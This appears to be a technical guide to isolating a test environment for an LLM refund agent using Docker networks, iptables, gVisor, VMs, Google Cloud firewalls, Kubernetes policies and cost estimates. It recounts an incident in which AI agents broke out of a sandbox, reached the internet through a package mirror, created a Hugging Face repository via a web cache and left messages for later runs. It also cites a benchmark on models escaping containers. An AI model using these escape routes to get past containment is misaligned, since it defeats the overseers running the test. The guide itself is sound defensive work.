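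A caching mirror fetches a package from the registry the first time an agent requests it, then keeps a copy. OpenAI used mirrors to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installs more reliable. Mirrors also reduce traffic. If each of the shop's runs downloads the same 200 MB of packages, downloads from the registry fall from 200 GB to 200 MB in total. However, a mirror adds a fairly complex server to the testbed that takes requests from agents and has its own internet access.

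With a read-only snapshot, the tester copies selected packages in advance and offers them from a folder or simple file server that has no connection to the registry. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI argued for something similar after the OpenAI incident, telling the technology news site The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" because agents could ask people or other agents outside to put packages in a read-only location. That seems right for a team that needs a handful of packages. It would be slower for a laboratory with thousands of varied tasks, because a person or agent must handle each request. If that agent has internet access, it becomes part of the boundary.

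A snapshot also keeps package versions the same from run to run, which makes results easier to compare. But installing a package the tester didn't foresee will fail, and that can make a task impossible.

The last option is a prebuilt image, a container template with the packages already installed, so the agent needs no package source during the run. But the test then can't show whether the agent would choose the right package or install it correctly.

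The refund agent could have its usual packages in the image and a small snapshot for odd receipt formats. When an install fails because a package is missing, the tester can add it and repeat the run.

### Transitive paths and independent layers

A caching mirror gives an agent an indirect path to the internet by design, so the agent may be able to bypass the firewall in front of it. In OpenAI's incident, one agent took control of the VM around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the mirror.

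After the compromise in early July, OpenAI brought a rebuilt mirror online on July 6 and restricted the requests that agents could make, but by July 8 agents were again using a mirror to leave each other messages. OpenAI also ran a web cache that gave some workloads controlled access to internet content. In May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, so the cache was passing on requests that made changes as well as fetching pages.

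The tester therefore has to examine every permitted service, including the DNS resolver, the mail server and the proxy itself. This means checking what the service can reach, whether an agent can make it contact a destination the agent chooses, and whether an agent can store anything there that other runs will read. Each service then needs its own allowlist. A mirror, for example, should be able to contact only its registry and should hold no credential for publishing there.

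OpenAI is adding two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run. It is using two because any single control may have an undiscovered flaw or a wrong setting, and an agent would have to get past both. For the shop, the inner layer could be a container network that connects only to the proxy. The outer layer could be a firewall that lets only the proxy out, and only to listed destinations. If someone connected the agent's container to the wrong network, the outer firewall would still block its outbound traffic.

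The layers are independent only if one mistake or one stolen password can't disable both. For example, two rules generated from the same faulty list will have the same gap. Even independent layers don't help if both allow access to a mirror that can reach the whole internet. This is presumably why OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services as well.

The shop can avoid most of this work by running the harness outside the sandbox, replacing the payment and email services with mocks, and getting packages from a snapshot. The sandbox then needs no outbound destinations, so both layers can block all outbound traffic.

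## Building a local testbed on Docker networks

The refund agent's testbed needs a container for the agent, a test database, mocks of the mailbox, payment and email services, and possibly a way to install Python packages. The shop can run all of these on one machine and use Docker networks to control what each can connect to.

### An ordinary network and an internal one

Docker Compose starts a group of containers from a single text file. If the file lists the agent, database and mocks but no networks, Compose puts them on an ordinary bridge network, which works like a switch inside the host. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on this network can find each other by name and connect on any port, while containers on other networks can't reach them. The agent can also reach whatever the host can, including the internet and the office file server.

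A named network is still better than Docker's default one. Containers join the default network unless someone chooses another, so the agent could share it with an unrelated project's database.

Adding `internal: true` to the network removes outbound access. Docker then gives the containers no default route and adds firewall rules that drop traffic to and from other networks, but some kinds of access remain.

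The agent can still look up names through a DNS server that Docker runs at 127.0.0.11 for containers on named networks. This server normally forwards names it doesn't know to the host's DNS servers. Ubuntu's *CVE 2024 29018* describes a flaw that sometimes allowed this forwarding from internal networks too, so a container could leak data in its lookups. Docker fixed the flaw in version 26.0.0. According to the release notes on GitHub, the fix covers containers connected only to an internal network, so attaching the agent to a second, ordinary network brings the forwarding back. simedw still treats DNS as a gap in internal networks and blocks it with a firewall, which is a reasonable second layer.

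The agent can also connect to the host. Docker normally gives the host an address on each bridge, and a container can use it to reach any program on the host that listens on that address or on all addresses. A developer's machine may run several such programs, including a local copy of the shop's website connected to live services. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* describes a gateway mode for internal networks, `isolated`, that leaves the host without an address on the bridge.

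The containers can still reach each other, so if the mock payment service has a page where testers edit its responses, the agent can open that page.

Publishing a port makes it available outside the container's network. Docker publishes it on all the host's addresses by default, so other machines can often connect. Putting `127.0.0.1:` before the port number limits access to the host. Docker doesn't publish ports for a container that has only an internal network, so a developer who wants to browse the test database may also connect it to an ordinary network. This gives the database internet access and gives the agent an indirect path to the internet through the database. The developer can avoid this by running the database's command-line client inside its container.

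### The Compose file

The file below puts the agent, database and mocks on an internal network called `sandbox`. Only the proxy is also on an outer network, so all outbound traffic must go through it.

```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: refund-agent:test
    command: sleep infinity
    user: "1000"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    cpus: 1
    mem_limit: 2g
    pids_limit: 200
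    environment:
      HTTPS_PROXY: http://proxy:3128
    networks: [sandbox]

  db:
    image: postgres:18
    environment:
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: test-only
    networks: [sandbox]

  mocks:
    image: refund-mocks:test
    networks: [sandbox]

  proxy:
    image: ubuntu/squid
    configs:
      - source: squid
        target: /etc/squid/squid.conf
    networks: [sandbox, outside]

networks:
  sandbox:
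    internal: true
    enable_ipv6: false
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4: isolated
  outside:
    enable_ipv6: false
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.name: testbed-out

configs:
  squid:
    content: |
      http_port 3128
      acl CONNECT method CONNECT
      acl tls port 443
      acl packages dstdomain pypi.org files.pythonhosted.org
      http_access allow CONNECT tls packages
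      http_access deny all
```

Each entry under `services` is one container, and `image` names the template Docker creates it from. The shop has to build `refund-agent:test` and `refund-mocks:test` itself, but the other two images are public.

The agent's container has nothing to run on its own, so `sleep infinity` keeps it running while the harness sends it commands from outside through Docker. The shop's `issue_refund` and `send_email` tools should also make their calls from inside this container, not from the harness. The harness has wider network access, and in `isolated` mode it can't reach the mocks over the network.

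The next three lines limit the privileges of the agent's code. `user` runs it as an ordinary user, `cap_drop` removes the special privileges that Linux can grant to a process, and `security_opt` stops it from gaining privileges by starting a privileged program. `cpus`, `mem_limit` and `pids_limit` cap its processor time, memory and number of processes, so a runaway script can't stall the other runs.

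`HTTPS_PROXY` holds the proxy's address and applies only to HTTPS, so plain HTTP requests to the mocks bypass the proxy. The agent joins only `sandbox`, so its only route out is through the proxy.

The database needs a password to start, and this one works nowhere else. The mocks need only a network.

The proxy is Squid, which INNOQ's developer uses. Its `configs` lines take the text at the bottom of the file and put it where Squid expects its settings. Those settings make Squid listen on port 3128 and allow only CONNECT requests to port 443 on two exact hostnames, PyPI's index and the server that holds its files.

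Under `networks`, `internal` and the gateway mode work as described above. `enable_ipv6: false` keeps IPv6 off both networks, so IPv4 firewall rules cover all their traffic. The last option gives the outer bridge a fixed name that those rules can refer to.

The shop can start a run with `docker compose -p run1 up -d`. Compose prefixes container and network names with the name after `-p`, so each run gets its own sandbox. If every package comes from the image or a snapshot, the shop can delete the proxy, the outer network, the Squid settings and the `HTTPS_PROXY` entry. The agent then has no outside network access, which is the better choice for most of the shop's tests.

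### Firewall rules on a Linux host

The proxy itself can still connect to anything the host can. If an agent took control of it, the outer network would provide a route to the internet, the office and the host. Two rules on the host close the last two:

```
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i testbed-out \
  -d 10.0.0.0/8,172.16.0.0/12,192.168.0.0/16 -j DROP
sudo iptables -I INPUT -i testbed-out -j DROP
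```

The first rule drops traffic from the outer bridge to the private address ranges that homes and offices use. It goes in DOCKER-USER, a list that Linux checks before Docker's own rules. Docker warns that rules added to the end of the general forwarding list come too late, because Docker's rules may already have accepted the traffic. The second rule covers connections to the host itself, which Linux handles in a different list. If the host's DNS server is the office router, the first rule may also block the proxy's lookups. A `dns:` line in the Compose file can give the proxy a public DNS server instead.

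*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a similar laptop setup that also blocks the range that Tailscale, a VPN service, uses for its private networks. The proxy's own address fell inside one of the blocked ranges, so the agent needed an explicit exception to reach it.

Ubuntu's standard firewall tool, ufw, doesn't protect published ports. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that Docker redirects their traffic before ufw's rules apply, so a port can remain open even when ufw has a "deny" rule for it. Docker also supports nftables, the newer Linux firewall system, but according to Docker, a tester who switches to it has to move any DOCKER-USER rules over by hand. The two rules above disappear when the machine restarts unless the tester saves them.

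To limit the proxy's internet access as well, the tester would have to list PyPI's addresses, which change. The shop could reasonably accept the risk of leaving that access open on a machine that holds nothing valuable. For a more adversarial test, using a snapshot and no proxy would be safer.

### Docker Desktop on macOS and Windows

Containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop runs them in a Linux VM on macOS and Windows. The bridges exist inside that VM, so the host can't connect to a container's address directly. The iptables commands above don't work in a Mac's terminal, because macOS has neither iptables nor the bridge.

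Docker says Desktop intercepts containers' traffic and forwards it as if it came from the Docker application. A container with outbound access can therefore use the company VPN whenever the developer is connected to it. To a firewall on the Mac, all of this traffic comes from the Docker application, so the firewall can't easily block the testbed's proxy while allowing the developer's other containers.

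Docker Desktop provides a hostname, `host.docker.internal`, that resolves to the host. It is useful in ordinary development, but in this testbed it is another address to test from the agent's container before the first run. Docker Desktop also enables both IPv4 and IPv6 on new networks by default, so the Compose file explicitly turns IPv6 off.

An agent that breaks out of its container is still inside Docker Desktop's VM, though it may find folders there that Desktop shares with the host.

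### Settings that undo the isolation

A few common settings undo most of this isolation, and people usually add them for convenience, for example to fix a connection error or let an agent build its own containers. Running `docker inspect <container>` prints the settings in force, which may differ from what the tester thinks the Compose file contains.

| Setting | Effect | What the inspection shows |
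|---|---|---|
| Host networking | The container uses the host's own network | `NetworkMode` is `host` |
| Privileged mode | The container gets nearly all the powers of the host's administrator | `Privileged` is `true` |
| Mounted Docker socket | The agent can give orders to the host's Docker | `Mounts` lists `docker.sock` |
| Broad folder mount | The agent can read, and often change, the tester's files | `Mounts` lists a home folder or `/`; `RW` is `true` if writable |
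| Second network | The agent gets that network's routes | `Networks` lists more than `sandbox` |
| Port published everywhere | Other machines may be able to connect | `HostIp` is `0.0.0.0` or `::` |

The network rules don't apply to a container that uses host networking. Docker's *Host network driver* explains that such a container doesn't get its own IP address, and that Docker creates no firewall rules for it.

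The Docker socket is the file through which programs control Docker. An agent with access to the socket can start a new container with any mounts and networks, so Docker's *Isolation layers* equates mounting the socket with giving the agent full access to the tester's environment. Mounting it read-only doesn't help, because the agent can still send commands through it.

A tester should run `docker network inspect` on every network the agent has joined and check that `Internal` is `true`. A spelling mistake or an old network with the same name could leave the agent on a non-internal network.

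### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Even a correctly configured container shares the host's kernel. In May 2026, Docker tightened its default security settings twice within a week because of a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the first change broke some 32-bit programs. Version 29.10.1, released on November 24, fixed a flaw in Docker itself that could make a read-only folder mount writable. Isolation therefore depends on regular updates to both the kernel and Docker.

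*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tested whether models could escape deliberately weakened containers when told to. Leading models reliably exploited common misconfigurations, and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark.

A tester who wants a stronger boundary than a plain container has three main options. The first is gVisor, a program that acts as the container's kernel. It handles most requests from the agent's code and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. The tester can also give each run its own microVM, or install Docker in an ordinary VM and run the whole Compose file there.

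| Boundary | Kernel that serves the agent's code | Exposed by a flaw in that kernel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's | The host and all runs | None beyond Docker |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, in front of the host's | The gVisor process, which still has limited access to the host's kernel | Slower system calls; some software won't run |
| MicroVM | Its own | That run | Extra memory for each run |
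| Container inside a VM | The VM's | All runs in that VM | A VM to set up and update |

gVisor takes the least work to add. After installing it, the tester adds `runtime: runsc` to the agent's entry in the Compose file. simedw's team runs gVisor in production and reports one odd problem. It removes the container's address from the network interface as it starts, so a team that reuses network setups between runs has to restore the address each time. The shop creates new networks for every run and wouldn't notice.

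Winninger uses a VM by default and containers only when the agent needs the GPU. Winninger rejects gVisor because its GPU support is experimental, and Firecracker because it can't share host folders the way the setup requires. Neither limitation affects the shop, because its agent doesn't need a GPU and shouldn't have access to host folders.

For the refund agent, one VM with Docker inside seems the best compromise. It keeps the host's kernel out of reach, the Compose file works unchanged, and the tester can use iptables inside the VM even on a Mac. The runs share the VM's kernel, but this matters less here because they all use the same invented customers. Someone testing hacking agents should use a separate VM for each run.

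### Docker Sandboxes as a microVM testbed

Docker Sandboxes is Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs, controlled with the `sbx` command. Each sandbox has its own Docker Engine, the program that runs containers, so the agent can build and start containers without touching the host's Docker. The agent also has administrator rights inside the VM, because Docker relies on the VM for isolation rather than on restrictions inside it.

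All outgoing TCP traffic, including web requests, passes through a proxy on the host. Docker's *Default security posture* states that the proxy blocks any destination without an allow rule. UDP is off by default, and the sandbox's DNS resolver follows the same policy as the proxy. Sandboxes can't connect to each other over the network. The proxy can also add the model provider's API key to outgoing requests. This setup suits finished coding agents, and the University of Cambridge uses the product experimentally for them.

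Some defaults are too permissive for a testbed. `sbx run` mounts the current folder with write access unless the tester specifies another, so the agent can change scripts that later run on the host when a developer builds or commits code. A "clone" mode gives the agent a private copy of a code repository, but the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including uncommitted password files. Creating the sandbox with `sbx create` and no folder avoids both problems.

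By default, sandboxes also forward the host's SSH agent, a program that holds a developer's remote-login keys and uses them on request. Code in the sandbox can't read the keys, but it can use them through the program to log in to other machines. If the keys open a production server and the network policy allows a connection to it, the LLM agent can log in there. The tester should turn forwarding off.

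By default, sandboxes for supported agents share a folder of instructions and scripts called "skills". A sandbox with write access can change what the others load, much as OpenAI's agents left notes for later runs. The option `--skills=off` disables this sharing.

Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets for the network policy. "Open" allows everything. "Balanced" blocks by default but allows AI providers, package sources, code hosts and common cloud services. Its allowlist includes Azure's file storage, where anyone can open an account, and Docker warns that an entry such as `*.googleapis.com` covers far more than AI services. "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the model provider. The shop should start with "Locked Down" and add only the model provider's address and, if necessary, PyPI's two hosts.

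The shop could run its Compose file inside a sandbox, but the agent there controls the Docker Engine that enforces the file's networks. The agent could join the outer network, read the mocks' code or edit the refund records that the tester uses for grading. Only the VM and the proxy on the host would still contain it. The shop would do better to run the database and mocks on the host and let the sandbox's policy permit connections to them. Local MCP servers also run on the host, outside the VM, so their tools have the host's access regardless of the sandbox's policy.

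### How many runs fit on one machine

Each refund run needs 2 virtual CPUs and 4 GB of memory in total. The Compose file allocates half of each to the agent. A machine with 32 virtual CPUs and 64 GB of memory can hold 16 runs at once. Each run takes 20 minutes, so 1,000 runs take 63 rounds, or 21 hours.

This leaves no memory for the operating system. Doing 15 runs at once is more realistic, and the work then takes a little over 22 hours. Processor time is more flexible, because an agent probably spends much of each run waiting for the model. The tester could measure memory use in a few runs and lower the 4 GB if the runs need less.

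The Compose file gives the outer bridge a fixed name, so a second copy can't start unless it uses a different name. Docker's built-in address ranges also limit the number of copies. They allow 31 networks, and Docker's default network takes one. Each copy of the Compose file creates two, so there is room for 15 copies but not 16.

Both problems go away if the runs share one outer network. The tester creates this network once, with the fixed bridge name and IPv6 off, and replaces the settings under `outside` in the Compose file with the network's name and `external: true`. Sixteen runs then need only 17 networks. Setting `com.docker.network.bridge.enable_icc` to `false` on the shared network stops the proxies from connecting to each other, so the network doesn't become a channel between runs.

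Downloads can also be a bottleneck. The workload downloads 200 GB over 21 hours, an average of about 21 megabits per second. Many office connections can handle that, but colleagues may notice a slower connection. Serving the data from a snapshot on the same machine removes this traffic.

### The developer's laptop and its network

A laptop is convenient for building the testbed but poorly suited to running it unattended. It probably holds the developer's email, browser sessions and cloud credentials, so any mistake in the isolation exposes more than it would on a spare machine. It also sleeps when someone closes the lid, and it moves between networks that have different devices on them.

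A home network may include a router with its original password and a storage drive full of family documents. An office network may include internal websites that are open to anyone on it. None of these appear on a list of production systems, but an agent that scans them or logs in harms other people's property. The rule against private addresses matters most here, and on a Mac this is a good reason to run Docker inside a separate VM.

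Other machines on the local network can also connect to the laptop. Before version 28, Docker let them reach even unpublished container ports in some configurations. Current versions block this, but if a test database's port is published on all addresses, anyone on the same café Wi-Fi can still reach it, and only the password `test-only` protects the data.

A spare desktop with a fresh installation, no personal accounts and its own guest network would avoid most of these risks. The shop could write and debug the Compose file on a laptop with invented data, then move it to the desktop for the 1,000 runs.

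## Building a cloud testbed in a separate project

The shop can run its Compose file in the cloud almost unchanged, with a separate virtual machine for each run. The cloud provides a firewall outside those machines, where the agent can't edit it, and enough capacity for fifty runs at once. It also adds routes out of the testbed that a laptop doesn't have, mostly through the provider's own services. Google Cloud is the main example here, and AWS and Azure have similar products.

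### The project and the policies above it

Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree, with an organisation at the top, then folders, then projects. The shop could create a folder called `testbeds` and put a project called `refund-testbed` in it, with its own billing account. The project should have no network link to production, which rules out a VPN, network peering and Shared VPC (where one project uses another project's network).

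A project administrator can usually change the project's firewall, and so can an agent that obtains the administrator's credentials. Neither can change settings on the folder that contains the project. According to Google Cloud's *Managed constraints*, a policy set on a folder applies to every project inside it. A dry-run mode lets the shop test a policy before enforcing it.

Several defaults are worth overriding at this level. Any virtual machine may have a public address by default, and Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* lists a constraint that forbids this. That constraint covers only IPv4, so the shop should also create its networks without IPv6. Projects may also use every Google service by default, according to Google Cloud's *Available constraints*, but the shop can limit them to the few the testbed needs. Another constraint restricts network peering.

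When a policy blocks an action, the error message normally identifies the constraint, as in Google Cloud's example of a database that isn't allowed to have a public address. An engineer in a hurry may then ask for an exception, so someone else should have the power to grant it.

The folder can also have its own firewall policy. Google Cloud's *Evaluation order for firewall policies and rules* explains that Google checks the organisation's policy first, then each folder's, and later the project's rules. A matching "allow" or "deny" rule ends the process, while `goto_next` leaves the decision to the next level. The shop's folder policy could contain two outbound rules, `goto_next` for the testbed's address range and "deny" for everything else. The project's administrators could then tighten the rules but not open a route to the internet.

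This order can also prevent the folder's "deny" rule from blocking traffic. If someone has written a broad "allow" rule for the whole organisation, perhaps for a monitoring service, Google applies that rule first. The command `gcloud compute instances network-interfaces get-effective-firewalls` lists the rules that apply to a machine, including inherited ones.

A shop that signed up with an ordinary Google account may have no organisation, and without one it can't use folders or these policies. It can create an organisation through Cloud Identity, Google's service for managing staff accounts. A standalone project would probably be enough to test the refund agent, but the only firewall would be the project's own.

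### A network that denies outbound traffic

A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network inside a cloud. Google Cloud's *Allow egress traffic using a global network firewall policy* describes a built-in rule, with the lowest possible priority, that lets any machine in a Google VPC send traffic to any address. Cloudaware's *Google GCE Network has no egress deny Firewall Rule* recommends overriding it with a low-priority rule that denies all outbound traffic, so that administrators have to permit each exception.

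The ready-made network called `default` has a further problem. Google Cloud fills it with rules that accept remote logins from anywhere on the internet and all TCP connections between its machines. The shop should create its own network, which starts without these rules:

```
gcloud compute networks create testbed --subnet-mode=custom

gcloud compute networks subnets create runs --network=testbed \
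  --region=us-central1 --range=10.0.0.0/24

gcloud compute firewall-rules create deny-out --network=testbed \
  --direction=EGRESS --action=DENY --rules=all \
  --destination-ranges=0.0.0.0/0 --priority=65000

gcloud compute firewall-rules create proxy-out --network=testbed \
  --direction=EGRESS --action=ALLOW --rules=tcp:3128 \
  --destination-ranges=10.0.0.10/32 --priority=1000

gcloud compute firewall-rules create harness-out --network=testbed \
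  --direction=EGRESS --action=ALLOW --rules=tcp:22 \
  --destination-ranges=10.0.0.0/24 --priority=1000 \
  --target-service-accounts=harness@refund-testbed.iam.gserviceaccount.com

gcloud compute firewall-rules create harness-in --network=testbed \
  --direction=INGRESS --action=ALLOW --rules=tcp:22 --priority=1000 \
  --source-service-accounts=harness@refund-testbed.iam.gserviceaccount.com

gcloud compute instances create run-001 --zone=us-central1-a \
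  --machine-type=e2-standard-2 --subnet=runs --image=refund-runner \
  --no-address --no-service-account --no-scopes
```

The first two commands create an IPv4 network with one range of addresses. `deny-out` blocks all outbound traffic, including traffic between machines in the testbed. `proxy-out` makes an exception for a proxy at 10.0.0.10. Rules with lower priority numbers take precedence, so `proxy-out` overrides `deny-out`.

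The harness runs on its own machine and logs in to the run machines on port 22 to send commands. `harness-out` and `harness-in` permit these connections. Google's firewall lets replies through on any connection it has allowed, so the run machines can reply to the harness but can't start a connection to it.

The last command creates a machine for one run. `--no-address` gives it no public address. `refund-runner` is an image the shop has built that already contains Docker, the Compose file and all the containers, because the machine can't download them. The next two options keep cloud credentials off the machine. On the machine, the agent's container runs on an internal Docker network, as in the local testbed. If the agent breaks out of its container, the cloud firewall still restricts its traffic.

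In Google's firewall, a rule with no stated direction applies to incoming traffic, so a "deny" rule written that way leaves outbound traffic open. New rules also affect only new connections. If a tester sees an agent sending data somewhere, stopping the machine is safer than adding a "deny" rule, which wouldn't end the existing connection.

Google also blocks outgoing mail on port 25 by default, but not on ports 465 and 587, which most programs use to submit mail. So the refund agent still needs the default-deny rule and a mock to prevent stray emails.

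### The proxy and its NAT

The shop could run Squid on a small machine or use Google's managed equivalent. Google Cloud's *Secure Web Proxy overview* describes a forward proxy that blocks everything until the customer writes an allow rule. Rules can depend on a request's source as well as its destination. For example, the harness's account could reach the model provider, while the run machines could reach only PyPI's two hosts. The proxy handles only IPv4, and decrypting HTTPS traffic is optional.

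SAP Emarsys' *Using Egress Proxy in Multi Region (Secure Web Proxy/SWP)* describes a working example of this arrangement. The company blocks outbound traffic from its multi-region clusters by default, and software reaches outside websites through a Secure Web Proxy that permits only listed domains. The instructions mention the proxy only for hosts outside Google Cloud, so traffic to Google's own services presumably takes another route.

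The Squid container in the Compose file can't open connections to the internet from a run machine, so it has to send its requests to the cloud proxy. Two extra lines in its settings do this:

```
cache_peer 10.0.0.10 parent 3128 0 no-query
never_direct allow all
```

The request then passes two allowlists on different machines. The local testbed's rule against private addresses needs an exception for 10.0.0.10. If all packages come from the image or a snapshot, the tester can leave Squid out and limit `proxy-out` to the harness.

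Only the proxy needs NAT. According to the consultancy DoiT, Google automatically creates a NAT gateway with each Secure Web Proxy, and only proxies in the same region and network can use it. The tester shouldn't add a second gateway for the run machines, because then only `deny-out` would keep them off the internet, and one mistaken "allow" rule would let them reach it.

A drawback of the managed proxy is that its allowlist has no second firewall behind it, because Google's outbound VPC rules apply to traffic from virtual machines and the proxy isn't one of the shop's machines. If the shop runs Squid on its own virtual machine, it can add that second firewall. Google's firewall can match domain names, but Google Cloud notes that this feature checks only the IP address a name resolves to. Filtering by full URL requires a more expensive tier.

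### DNS and the metadata service

Every Google Cloud virtual machine can contact a metadata server at 169.254.169.254, and no firewall rule can prevent it. The server provides the machine's network settings, the time and information about the machine. It also answers DNS lookups, so data can leak through them despite `deny-out`.

A Cloud DNS server policy can close this gap by sending the network's lookups to a name server that the tester controls. The server should refuse all outside names except the hosts on the proxy's allowlist. It has to resolve those because Secure Web Proxy also uses Cloud DNS. The agent's container already has some protection, because current versions of Docker don't forward lookups from internal networks.

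The metadata server also issues credentials, which matters even more. A service account is an identity for software instead of a person. If a machine has one, any program on the machine can normally get a temporary token from the metadata server and use Google's services with the account's permissions. Google attaches a default service account to new machines unless the creator says otherwise, and in some organisations that account can edit most of the project. A tester who accepts the defaults may therefore give the agent a cloud credential without creating a key.

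Run machines don't need a service account, so the command above leaves it out. The metadata server still returns the machine's settings and startup script, so neither should contain a password.

The agent's container can't reach the metadata server from an internal network, but the Squid container can, and the local testbed's firewall rules don't cover its address. One more rule on the run machine fixes this:

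```
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -i testbed-out -d 169.254.169.254 -j DROP
```

### Google's services and other customers' storage

A machine without a public IP address can still reach Google's storage, databases and other services if its subnet has Private Google Access, which is turned on in Google's firewall tutorial. This is useful for ordinary servers, but in a testbed it could let the agent upload data to someone else's Google storage without contacting any host outside Google.

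`deny-out` blocks this route too, unless someone adds an exception for Google's addresses. The shop's run machines need nothing from Google during a run, so it is simplest to leave Private Google Access off and keep Google's hosts off the proxy's allowlist.

Other testbeds do need these services, for example to read test data from storage. For these, Google offers VPC Service Controls, which sets a service perimeter around one or more projects. It blocks requests to covered services that cross the perimeter, even if the caller has a valid credential. This would stop the testbed from uploading data to storage outside the perimeter, and would stop someone outside from reading the testbed's data with a stolen key.

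The perimeter covers only supported Google services. It doesn't block ordinary websites, including those that other customers host on Google's machines. It also allows requests between projects inside it, so the shop needs to give the testbed its own perimeter instead of adding it to production's. Google may also fail to recognise that a request came from the testbed if it left through a proxy, which is another reason to send Google traffic by the private route.

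### Peering and shared images

OpenAI includes cloud infrastructure and private network links among the possible paths out of a sandbox with no direct internet access. Peering is one such link. It lets machines in two VPC networks use each other's private addresses, though each network keeps its own firewall rules. Suppose the testbed is peered with a network of shared office tools, and a tester permits traffic to 10.0.0.0/8 so that the testbed's machines can talk to each other. That rule covers every address beginning with 10, which may include the office tools. The commands above permit a much smaller range, but not peering at all is safer.

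If the shop makes `refund-runner` from an image of a production server's disk, that image may contain live keys. An agent that can alter an image used by production can also affect live machines the next time they start. Xebia's *top 5 organization policy services for google cloud* describes a policy that limits which projects may supply images. The shop could use it to stop the testbed and production from using each other's images. Container images need the same separation, with a registry for each side.

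### One role can undo the separation

A network boundary stops the testbed from connecting to a production database, but it doesn't stop someone from deleting that database through Google's management API, because the request goes to Google and never enters the production network. Google checks the caller's roles to decide whether to carry out the request. A project is therefore also a permissions boundary, which holds only if no identity in the testbed has a role outside the project.

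In Google Cloud, a role on a project applies to everything in the project, and a role on the organisation applies to every project. Suppose the harness fails to create a run machine because it lacks permission, and an engineer fixes this by making its account an Editor of the whole organisation. Anyone who obtains the harness's token can now change machines in production and rewrite the testbed's firewall rules. They probably can't change the folder's policies, because that takes a separate role, but those policies don't protect production.

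The harness needs permission only to create and delete machines in `refund-testbed`. Developers shouldn't log in to Google's command-line tool on a run machine, because that leaves their own credentials there, often with far broader roles than the harness's. The testbed's accounts shouldn't have access to production resources, even to read test data. It is better to copy invented data into the project.

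### The same parts on AWS and Azure

| Part | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of separation | Project | Account | Subscription |
| Policies from above | Organisation policies | Service control policies | Azure Policy |
| Machine-level firewall | VPC firewall rules | Security groups | Network security groups |
| Its usual outbound default | Allows all | Allows all | Allows the internet |
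| Filter by domain name | Secure Web Proxy | Network Firewall and its proxy | Azure Firewall |
| DNS control | Cloud DNS policies | Resolver DNS Firewall | DNS security policy |
| Identity of a machine | Service account | Instance role | Managed identity |
| Limit on other customers' storage | VPC Service Controls | Endpoint policies | Network security perimeter |

The AWS counterparts don't match exactly. Service control policies limit what people and programs in an account may do, but they don't filter traffic. Security groups have no "deny" rules, so the tester removes the permissive outbound rule instead of overriding it. Security groups also don't filter traffic to AWS's metadata service or DNS resolver. A tester can make the metadata service harder to reach from containers by requiring its newer version and setting its hop limit (the number of network steps a reply may take) to 1.

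### Kubernetes and managed sandboxes

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. It places them in pods of one or more containers that share a network address. A team that already uses Kubernetes may prefer it to one virtual machine per run because it can start, place and remove many sandboxes automatically.

By default, a pod can connect to any other pod and to whatever its machine can reach. A network policy changes this. The following one blocks all outbound traffic from every pod in a namespace, a named section of the cluster:

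```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-out
  namespace: refund-runs
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
```

The empty `podSelector` matches every pod, and because the policy has no outbound rules, it blocks all outbound traffic. The tester then adds policies that allow particular destinations, such as the mocks and the proxy. Standard network policies can only add permissions, so this one won't override a colleague's policy that allows all outbound traffic.

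Kubernetes relies on the cluster's networking software to enforce network policies. Some clusters accept a policy without enforcing it or showing an error. Policies may also not apply to pods that use their host machine's network. Standard policies match addresses, ports and labels, so filtering by hostname requires a proxy or a vendor's extension.

Kubernetes also normally gives each pod a token for the cluster's management API. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` prevents this. Four of the 18 tasks in the escape benchmark by Marchand and colleagues involve cluster-level weaknesses, including exposed secrets and poor network policies. A testbed cluster should be separate from the production cluster because a namespace alone only weakly isolates an agent from live services.

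Several companies sell ready-made sandboxes for agents, and Google offers a gVisor-based one for its Kubernetes service. These products are designed mainly to isolate the agent's code from the host machine, which doesn't by itself restrict what the code can contact over the network. E2B and Modal, two hosted services, have traditionally given new sandboxes internet access unless the customer turned it off, because developers want to install packages. Defaults change with new versions, so the tester should set network access explicitly.

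### What the refund tests cost

The shop's 1,000 runs take 333 machine-hours. Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family* lists `e2-standard-2`, with 2 virtual CPUs and 8 GiB of memory, at about $0.067 an hour. *Google Compute Engine Machine Type e2-standard-2*, a third-party price table, lists the same price for Iowa, the region in the commands above. The runs need only 4 GiB of memory, and a custom machine with that amount would save about $3 in total.

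Google Cloud's *Cloud NAT pricing* lists NAT at $0.045 per GiB in either direction, $0.005 an hour for each public address, and up to $0.044 an hour for the gateway. Google Cloud's *Secure Web Proxy 定價* (in Chinese) lists the proxy at $1.25 an hour plus $0.0193 per GiB. The VPC rules that do most of the blocking are free, according to *Cloud Next Generation Firewall pricing*. Google doesn't charge for the incoming data itself, according to *Virtual Private Cloud pricing*.

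The table's figures use the highest gateway rate and rest on the assumption that Google bills the proxy's NAT at the ordinary rates. The 200 GB of downloads come to about 186 GiB.

| Charge | Fifty runs at once (6 h 40 min) | One run at a time (333 h) |
|---|---|---|
| Run machines | $22.34 | $22.34 |
| Proxy, hourly | $8.33 | $416.67 |
| Proxy, data | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| NAT, data | $8.38 | $8.38 |
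| NAT gateway and address, hourly | $0.33 | $16.33 |
| **Total** | **$42.98** | **$467.32** |

A harness machine with 4 virtual CPUs adds about 90 cents to the first total. Disks, logs and the model provider's charges are extra, and the model will probably cost more than everything in the table.

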